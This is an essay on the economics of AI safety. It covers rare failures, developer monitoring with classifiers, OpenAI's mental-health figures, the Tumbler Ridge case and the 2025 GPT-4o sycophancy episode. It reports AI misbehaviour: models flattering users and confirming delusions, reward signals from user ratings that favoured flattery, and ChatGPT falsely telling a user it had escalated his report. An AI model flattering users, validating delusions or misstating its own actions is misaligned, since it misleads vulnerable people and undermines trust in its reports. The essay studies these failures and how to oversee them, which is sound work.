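Even a developer with a safer product may not profit in the short run from advertising that corrects buyers' beliefs. In *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980) extended Spence's model by letting warranties and advertising affect buyers' perceptions. They found that misleading advertising about reliability can be profitable in the short run, but informative advertising never is.

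When buyers think a product is more reliable than it is, a firm that pays to correct them has to lower its price or offer a better warranty to keep the sale, while a firm that pays to mislead them further can raise its price. Scheffman and Appelbaum mention the Firestone 500 tyre and the Ford Pinto as cases where manufacturers had significant information about reliability and did not share it. They acknowledge that their short-run model leaves out reputation and the laws against deceptive advertising. These discourage lying but give a firm little reason to volunteer the truth.

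In theory, firms would have to disclose their failure rates anyway. The safest seller gains by publishing its rate, the next safest then publishes to avoid looking worse than it is, and this continues until buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Geistfeld finds it puzzling that this doesn't happen, and suggests that consumers may overreact to bad news. In the example, a seller that honestly announced a one-in-a-million failure rate might raise its buyers' λ from 0.01 to 4. They would then see its product as costing 5 cents per interaction, while a silent rival's would still appear to cost 0.2 cents.

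Warranties avoid part of this problem, because they cost more to offer on a riskier product. If developers promised $10,000 for every failure, the promise would cost 1 cent per interaction for the safer product and 10 cents for the more dangerous one. A buyer could choose the cheapest product with a full warranty and get the same protection as under strict liability. But buyers have to want the warranty. With λ at 0.01, they would value cover on the dangerous product at 0.1 cent per interaction, a hundredth of what it costs to provide. They might still treat the lack of a warranty as a warning, but only if they were already thinking about the risk. A warranty also pays out only on failures that somebody recognises and can prove.

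### Brands with something to lose

Reputation is probably a better reply than warranties, because it doesn't require buyers to understand the risk in advance. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that neither courts nor honesty makes firms keep their promises. A firm then keeps its promises about quality only if its future profits from loyal customers are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating them. This requires prices some way above the costs the firm could recover by leaving the market. Fierce price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to protect quality, because a firm with no margin has no future profits to lose.

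*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) derives the premium over cost that keeps a firm from cutting quality. If buyers discover quality one period after purchase, the premium equals that period's interest rate times the amount the firm would save by cutting quality. In the AI example, the safer product costs 0.9 cents more per interaction than the dangerous one. With an interest rate of 1% a month and buyers who notice any change within a month, a premium of 0.009 cents per interaction would be enough.

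The premium is much larger when failures are rare. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier working paper, defines γ as the probability that true quality goes unobserved in a given period, and gives safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. The interest rate *r* in the formula then becomes *r*/(1 − γ). Each month, a household using the dangerous product has about 87 interactions and a 0.09% chance of meeting a failure. If each household learned only from its own experience, γ would be about 0.999 and the premium just over 10 cents. But the safer product prevents only 9 cents of expected harm, so even a buyer who knew the true failure rates would not pay that much.

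Households learn partly from one another. Klein and Leffler assume the opposite extreme from learning alone, where every buyer hears of a single bad sale by the next period. They add in a footnote that when communication is less perfect, firms gain more from cheating and the required premium rises. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) shows that high-quality firms can end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, even if customers judge quality imperfectly. But at these failure rates, even if every household that experienced a failure cancelled, the dangerous product would lose less than one extra customer in 100 each year, which wouldn't make up for poor communication.

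A developer could lose more from a scandal that reaches customers who never experienced the failure. In the example, with 24 billion interactions a week, cutting safety spending from 1 cent to 0.1 cent per interaction would save about $11 billion a year. If exposure would destroy $100 billion of future profits, the saving is worth the risk only while the chance of exposure stays below about 11% a year. With 240,000 failures a week, the chance might be much higher than that, provided someone can connect the cases. The reputation argument is therefore fairly strong for large, profitable developers and for failures that make a recognisable story. The cost of real scandals to the firms responsible is an empirical question and depends heavily on publicity.

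### A fix that serves every user

In the example, the developer pays for safety again with each interaction. Daughety and Reinganum list this among the assumptions of their idealised model, and it fits car brakes better than software. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour and trains it out of an AI model pays mainly for the research and training, which benefit every copy of the model.

Suppose the failure rate depends on the developer's total safety spending and, as before, doubling the spending halves the rate. A developer with 100 times as many interactions as another gains 100 times as much from any given reduction in the rate. In the model, the larger developer does best by spending ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much per interaction, and its failure rate is a tenth of the smaller developer's.

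For the individual user, a developer's size can make up for its buyers' ignorance, which is a point in favour of the market. If a small developer whose buyers have a λ of 0.01 has a failure rate of one in 100,000, a developer 100 times its size with equally misinformed buyers would reach one in a million. But the larger developer should aim for one in 10 million, because safety costs it so much less per user, and its buyers' beliefs still give it too little reason to do so. It would also have ten times as many failures in total as the small developer, because it has 100 times the use at a tenth of the rate.

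Some safety costs grow with use, such as the computing power for a second model that checks every answer. Others recur because developers have to repeat part of the research and testing whenever they replace a model. Developers also have to pay fixed safety costs out of the margin between the price they charge and the cost of running the model, so they lose that funding if a price war eliminates the margin.

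The same economies of scale apply to finding failures. The economic models assume that firms know their own π(*x*) even when buyers don't. For a one-in-a-million fault, a firm has to discover π(*x*) first, and a developer with billions of interactions can spread the cost of the search over far more users than a small rival can.

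## What developers see across all their users

A developer's servers process every interaction, so the developer can examine all its users' records together. In this *aggregate view*, the one-in-a-million failure shows up as 24,000 cases a week. But nobody can read 24 billion interactions a week, so the developer has to find those cases.

### From conversations to rates

Developers usually start with a classifier, a program that scores messages or conversations for signs of a particular problem, such as a threat of violence. OpenAI runs automated tools on what users type and upload and on ChatGPT's replies. When the tools find a problem, ChatGPT typically warns the user or doesn't respond, and in rare cases OpenAI bans the account. Users can also report a shared chat, and software and trained staff review the reports.

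People still have to read some conversations, because classifiers make mistakes and somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes OpenAI as saying that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people also read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, hundreds of contractors read anonymised excerpts, summarise what the user wanted and rate alternative replies from one to seven. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree.

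Contractors reading excerpts at random would hardly ever see a tail failure. If 500 of them each read 100 excerpts a day, they would read a million in 20 working days. They would see a one-in-a-million fault about once a month, and would then have to recognise it.

How precisely a developer can measure a fault's rate depends on how many cases of it they find. If a random sample contains *k* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, so 100 cases give the rate to within about 20%. Finding 100 cases of a fault that occurs once in 100 interactions takes a sample of 10,000, which staff could read. For a one-in-a-million fault, it takes 100 million interactions, which is only 0.4% of a week's traffic in the example but far too much for people to read.

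Classifiers and targeted samples find only problems that somebody has already defined. To look for others, a developer can have a language model summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. To protect individuals, the system can hide groups with only a few people, but this also hides rare failures. If analysts study a million conversations and see only groups of at least 50, they will miss any fault that occurs in fewer than about one in 20,000 conversations.

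Developers therefore still learn of some problems because people write to them. In March 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a burst of puzzling emails about incredible conversations with it. The conversations had passed through OpenAI's own servers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users.

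### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

Seven months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, at 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people are in more than one group.

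| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated cut in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
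| Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first three rows are rates of risky situations, not model failures, because someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may get a good answer. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are unwell for other reasons.

The failure rate is the share of messages that present the risk multiplied by the share of those that ChatGPT handles badly. OpenAI published the first number but not the second. For the second, it said only that undesired responses had become 65% to 80% less frequent since the version of GPT-5 released that August. If ChatGPT had been mishandling 10% of messages with signs of suicidal thinking, a 65% cut would have taken the failure rate from one in 20,000 messages to about one in 57,000. If it had been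 mishandling 1%, the rate would have gone from one in 200,000 to about one in 570,000. At 3 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would still give about 370,000 bad responses a week in the first case and about 37,000 in the second.

The test scores don't measure how often the model fails in real use. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 91% score on suicide and self-harm therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer. The tests are useful for comparing versions of the model, although they may overstate the newer version's improvement. On the psychosis test, undesired responses fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real use.

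Clinicians who rated the responses agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, which would put the clinicians about midway between chance and perfect agreement. They were judging difficult cases and would presumably agree much more about ordinary ones. Still, the size of any improvement depends partly on whose idea of a good response OpenAI uses.

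The prevalence figures are hard to check. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by the Observer, reports that members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing don't know how the company arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania. One member called parts of the process opaque. OpenAI has said the estimates are uncertain and may change significantly, and it cautioned in October that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools were still changing. If the shares had stayed the same while the user base grew to 1.2 billion, 840,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

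### A hundred false alarms for every true one

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless messages it does not flag. Suppose both are 99% and one message in 10,000 is a true case. Among a million messages, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 true cases and 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 10,000. The developer therefore gets about 100 false alarms for each true case flagged.

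OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a footnote, it compares detecting these messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the same classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. Across 24 billion interactions a week, it would wrongly flag 240 million. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 100,000 people working full time.

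Many false alarms come from ordinary uses of language. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that some of these conversations may also be dangerous. A crime novelist and a person planning a murder might ask similar questions.

A developer can set a stricter threshold for flagging a message. Suppose this reduced false alarms to one in a million harmless interactions but also reduced sensitivity to 50%. For the one-in-a-million fault, the classifier would catch 12,000 true cases a week and miss another 12,000. It would also raise 24,000 false alarms. Fifteen people could review all 36,000 flags at one minute per flag. The developer could instead have a more capable AI model recheck everything the first classifier flags. If the second check was also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would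 reduce the 100 false alarms per true case to about one. In practice, both checks might wrongly flag the same messages, such as a realistic short story about suicide.

A developer can measure how common a problem is without finding every case. If it knows how often its classifier raises false alarms, it can subtract the expected number of them from the total number of flags. But for a rare problem, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If a developer believes that its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the true figure is 1.01%, it will estimate that a one-in-10,000 problem occurs in about one in 5,000 messages. It would do better to have people read a random sample of flagged messages. In this example, 10,000 flagged messages would contain about 98 true cases, enough to estimate the number of correct flags to within about 20%.

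The cases the classifier misses are harder to count. Suppose staff read 3,000 messages it did not flag and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, they can conclude only that it misses fewer than one case in 1,000 messages. That doesn't help if the problem occurs once in 10,000 messages, because the bound is ten times the problem's total rate. The developer can test the classifier on invented cases, but those will resemble the ones its staff have thought of.

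### Flags that nobody reads in time

A developer can estimate a rate from a sample of conversations, and it matters little if staff read the sample a month late. But to help or stop a particular person, someone has to read that person's conversation soon after the classifier flags it. If 50,000 flags arrive each week and reviewers clear 40,000, after a year the backlog is 520,000 and a new flag waits 13 weeks for review. The developer could have excellent statistics about people in danger while reaching hardly any of them in time. It can hire more reviewers or review the most alarming cases first, but the second option relies on the classifier to rank cases correctly.

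Reports from users may also go unanswered. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. The sample was small, and OpenAI may have read reports that it did not answer. But users who get no reply have little reason to report the next problem.

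Some users may think they have reported a failure when they haven't. Futurism writes that when a Canadian man named Brooks tried to report his ordeal with ChatGPT to OpenAI, the chatbot told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, ChatGPT could not do that.

### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shootings

After a developer finds a dangerous case and people promptly review it, the developer still has to decide what to do. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

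Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account without referring the user to the police. She opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

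OpenAI's reviewers could contact law enforcement if they saw an immediate risk of serious physical harm, and the company did not refer this case. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), Altman later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. Families have sued, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers the latest claims, which are unproven.

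The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but judging it fairly requires knowing how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025. Suppose there were 1,000, including hers, and she was the only one of those users who went on to attack anyone. A policy that reported her to police would also have given them the names of 999 people who were not going to hurt anybody. Some people would think that well worth it to save eight lives, while others would object to police visiting people who had only described violence to a chatbot.

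Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police, rather than the company's executives, should judge whether a threat is credible. The details of the case support him. OpenAI had the young woman's conversations, but SFist (2026) reports that local police already knew her, had visited her home over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

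Combining the flag with police records could have made a large difference. In the example, a flagged user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. Suppose police had previously removed guns from attackers' homes 50 times as often as from the homes of other flagged users. A flagged user with that history would then have an almost 5% chance of being an attacker. That may not justify an arrest, but it would be a good reason for another visit.

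OpenAI also faces criticism when it does report people. Al-Sibai describes the anger when the company disclosed that it scans conversations and may pass threats to the police. A developer that reports users more readily will upset some of the customers whose conversations it examines. Nearly all of these customers are harmless, and most will notice the surveillance more than the rare danger it is meant to catch.

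### Reasons to stay silent

A developer that looks for problems also creates evidence that it knew about them. If OpenAI had never scanned for violence, it would not have flagged the account, and there would have been no staff debate for journalists to uncover. The families could still have sued, but they could not have pointed to a warning the company had received. A rival that searches less will have fewer such records, even if its product is more dangerous.

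Publishing the results brings further risks. The Observer's investigation opens with a man who had a psychotic episode after long conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It then reports a study in which Grok was the most dangerous of five models tested. Yet its figure of 560,000 users showing signs of psychosis or mania each week comes from OpenAI. The article's introduction says chatbot dependence is reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people a week, leading to breakdowns and even deaths. This seems to treat OpenAI's count of people with possible symptoms as a count of people harmed by chatbots.

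Such coverage could easily lead readers to conclude that the mental-health problem is specific to ChatGPT. Without comparable figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether 0.07% is high or low, and a developer that publishes nothing gives its critics no number to quote. If every developer had to publish the same measure, publishing would do much less damage to a developer's reputation, because it would look bad only if its rate was worse than its rivals'. Legal reporting requirements could bring this about.

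OpenAI nevertheless published its figures voluntarily, which is evidence against the view that developers always hide what they know. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also published rates of harmful patterns from a study of 1.5 million conversations. Scheffman and Appelbaum's short-run model of advertising doesn't predict these disclosures, but a developer may care more about the trust of regulators, employees and large customers than about a few bad headlines.

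The timing also helps to explain OpenAI's decision. Its problem was already public, since in April 2025 it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update within days for being too sycophantic. It released the October figures with news of the improved responses, which were a partial solution. A developer has much less reason to announce a failure that nobody else has noticed and that it doesn't yet know how to fix. If developers choose when to publish, they will tend to tell the public about the problems they have made progress on.

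OpenAI disclosed the disagreement among its clinicians and the limits of its tests, but outsiders still had to take its word for the rates. An independent evaluator with access to a developer's records could check them without making anyone's conversations public. Developers have begun to give evaluators access, though mainly to assess their systems' safety rather than to count affected users. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its internal tools and systems. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

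## Harmful responses that users rate highly

A developer that can search all its conversations still has to decide which responses were good, and the cheapest way is to ask users. ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer can use the ratings to compare two versions of a model before a release or to train the next one. Ratings can change a product before anyone cancels a subscription, and people on free versions can give them too.

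User ratings are good at detecting failures that annoy people. But someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may be happiest with a "yes" that prolongs the quarrel. They have read the whole response and approve of it. In Spence's model, a developer spends nothing on reducing a risk that buyers ignore, because those buyers have a λ of zero. If buyers enjoy the failure, their λ is in effect negative, and a developer that simply followed demand would pay to make the failure more common.

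Collecting more ratings makes this problem worse. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 55% of honest ones. If a developer collects 100 ratings of each, the honest answers will score higher by luck about one time in five. With 100,000 ratings of each, the flattering answers will almost always score higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened to ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to sample prompts, and OpenAI scores them using several *reward signals*, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

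Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest response wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering response wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would therefore reverse the result, even though each would look harmless separately.

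The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet the release process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update despite a few testers' unease.

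The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

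A model can please its trial users and then cause an outcry within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Users might enjoy compliments on the first day but tire of them by the third. A/B tests also report averages. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer the new version, 35% mildly prefer the old one and 5% find the new one alarming. The new version would win by 60 to 40. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the alarmed 5% would be 25 million people, and some of them would complain publicly.

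OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most of these changes make it easier for OpenAI's staff to overrule what users seem to want. That is sensible, but it means the company must sometimes hold back a version that its own tests suggest users prefer.

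### Why people prefer the flattering answer

We can't tell from the GPT-4o episode how much of the favourable feedback was due to flattery, because the update changed several things at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flattery in experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science).

They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that took a clear side. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. A typical model took no clear side in most of its responses to the harmful acts, so the share of all responses that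 endorsed them was lower than 47%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

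After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Trust in both the model's competence and its integrity was 6% to 9% higher across the experiments that reported it.

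People trusted the same advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Stanford (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually put their support in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

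The experiments measured only what people said they would do after one conversation, so the 13% is a difference in stated intentions and doesn't mean 13% more customers. They also compared supportive responses with disapproving ones, and a tactful response between the two might lose a developer much less business. The people in the live chats may sometimes have been right about their conflicts, in which case their greater confidence was not a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders had already judged them, although those outsiders were Reddit users with their own norms.

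*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science by Meng, calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on user preferences, but questions the methods of a study by Cheng and colleagues. They replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Their results held when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online workers. They don't know whether a user's close friends would give answers closer to the models' or further from them.

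Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a later experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People liked the agreeable chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

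People felt they learned more from being challenged, which offers some hope for the market because a developer could sell a more critical assistant to people who want to learn. The technical change may also be easy. Lee also reports a simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut responses that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But customers would have to want that setting, and the people who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

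Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Business Standard describes a 2026 study in Nature of five models that researchers had trained this way. The models did worse on medical knowledge and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. A developer that trained a model only to be more pleasant might therefore make it less reliable on matters that users can't easily check.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

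Experiments show what people prefer in a dispute that researchers have chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude to see whether people also approve of harmful responses in ordinary use. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, and the conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025.

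The researchers call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's true values or what they did next, the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. For example, repeatedly sending a partner whatever Claude drafts could be disempowering, though asking for help with a difficult message isn't by itself.

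A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. The scale has only four levels, though, and many grades could still have differed by one level, so the rates are approximate.

The table combines the rates with the results for users' ratings. Anthropic published the rates in its summary of the study.

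| | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgements | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of severe potential | Claude confirms a delusion | User relies on Claude for moral judgements | User leaves many decisions to Claude |
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 conversations | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
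| Share of thumbs-up ratings when potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Share of thumbs-up ratings when the distortion seemed to have happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

These rates count whole conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with failure rates per interaction, but they are far higher than one in a million. The researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If these cases were spread evenly, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a one in four chance of encountering one within a year. If frequency were all that mattered, buyer feedback ought to penalise a failure this common.

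The cases are spread unevenly. The researchers tracked four *amplifying factors*, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability (such as an acute crisis), 1 in 1,200 showed severe emotional attachment to Claude, 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on it, and 1 in 3,900 showed users treating it as a supreme authority. The potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of each factor.

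Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. Users presented a theory, such as that their relatives and the police were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then often built on the theory and returned for more confirmation. Claude rarely fabricated information outright. These users were asking for agreement, so a thumbs-up shows only that they got what they wanted.

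The ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked one of the buttons. People who click may differ from those who don't, and they tend to click when a conversation was unusually good or bad. The researchers also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful response. People who discuss their personal lives may give kinder ratings whatever the AI says, but this is less likely to explain the pattern because it held within every topic. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a critical model, and also found that people preferred the sycophantic one. Together, the two studies are good evidence that users reward some harmful responses.

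Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The ratings are lower partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Many others who regretted what they did would not have returned to change their rating.

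OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could detect some of this regret. A developer that asked users a month later about the advice they had followed would hear about some of the damaged relationships. But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave above-average ratings. Most of them kept believing it, even when they had lost money or relationships by acting on it. These users would probably give another favourable rating if asked again after a month.

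Measuring how much people use a product has a similar weakness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on AI and delusions, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed a delusion. The endorsement may not have kept people talking, since a person with a strong delusion might both talk more and attract more endorsement. Either way, a developer that counted long conversations as successes would tend to favor those in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion.

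Instead of training directly on raw ratings, a developer can train a *preference model*, a separate AI model that predicts which of two responses people would favour, using examples that reflect honesty and safety as well as popularity. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering responses. Claude wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the one it rated highest. The share of disempowering responses among its picks hardly changed as the number of options grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had preferred them. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model didn't reduce the problem either.

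### Why complaints worked in April 2025

The GPT-4o episode is also good evidence for the market argument, because commercial pressure corrected sycophancy. OpenAI released a worse product, people objected, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, with no regulator or court involved.

Part of the explanation is that the flattery was so widespread. Suppose one response in ten was absurdly flattering. If each user had 20 interactions a week, about 88% of users, or 440 million out of 500 million, would see at least one such response that week. If one in 1,000 of them complained, OpenAI would receive 440,000 complaints. Now suppose the fault occurred once in a million interactions. About 10,000 people would see it in a week, and at the same rate ten would complain. If most of the 10,000 liked the response, there might be no complaints.

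The flattery was also easy to recognise. Users had known a less gushing version of ChatGPT the week before and could see that ordinary remarks didn't deserve so much praise. It is much harder to notice when a chatbot agrees too readily with a private suspicion, especially for the person who holds it. OpenAI's leaders had received the emails about incredible conversations in March, before the April update, so restoring an earlier version may have removed the flattery users complained about but not the behaviour behind those conversations.

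Hands-on testing, which OpenAI now emphasizes, has the same limitation. Testers can notice a change in the model's general manner, as some did in April, but they try so few interactions that they are unlikely to see it encourage a rare delusion.

Complaints may also push developers to remove the obvious kind of sycophancy first. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some Reddit users say more recent versions of ChatGPT flatter them much less, some say it is as bad as ever, and others suspect that the flattery has become harder to detect. When the article's writer claimed that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT agreed with "part of that". When she claimed in a new conversation that it had made them lonelier, the answer began "Broadly, yes". This small test doesn't prove bias, because the evidence may favour the second view. But a user who made only one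 of the claims would have no second answer to compare.

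## Failures concentrated among vulnerable and atypical users

In the Claude conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose with a user's vulnerability, attachment and dependence. Some users were therefore at much greater risk than others, but the calculations so far have mostly used the same risk for every interaction.

Suppose instead that an assistant fails once in a million interactions overall, but all the failures fall on 0.1% of users, who use it as often as everyone else. Those users then face a failure rate of one in 1,000 interactions. At 20 interactions a week, about 65% of them would experience at least one failure within a year.

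| | Failures spread evenly | All failures fall on 0.1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a week among 1.2 billion users | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Failure rate for the people at risk | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who meet the failure within a year | 1.25 million | 780,000 |
| People who meet it at least twice | 650 | 330,000 |

If all 1.2 million people in the group left, the developer would lose 0.1% of its users.

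Concentration makes these failures easier to learn about. A member of the group waits about 50 weeks on average to see one, rather than 960 years. A tester who knows whom to study is as likely to find the failure in 3,000 interactions with members of the group as in 3 million chosen at random. But a tester who studies only people outside the group will never find it.

### The undecided buyer

Even if everyone in the group understood the risk, a developer might have little reason to reduce it. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, explain that a firm with market power chooses how safe to make its product to suit undecided buyers. They credit the underlying point to a 1975 paper by Spence. Committed customers also benefit from a safer product, but everyone pays the same price, so the firm can't charge them more for it without losing the undecided buyers.

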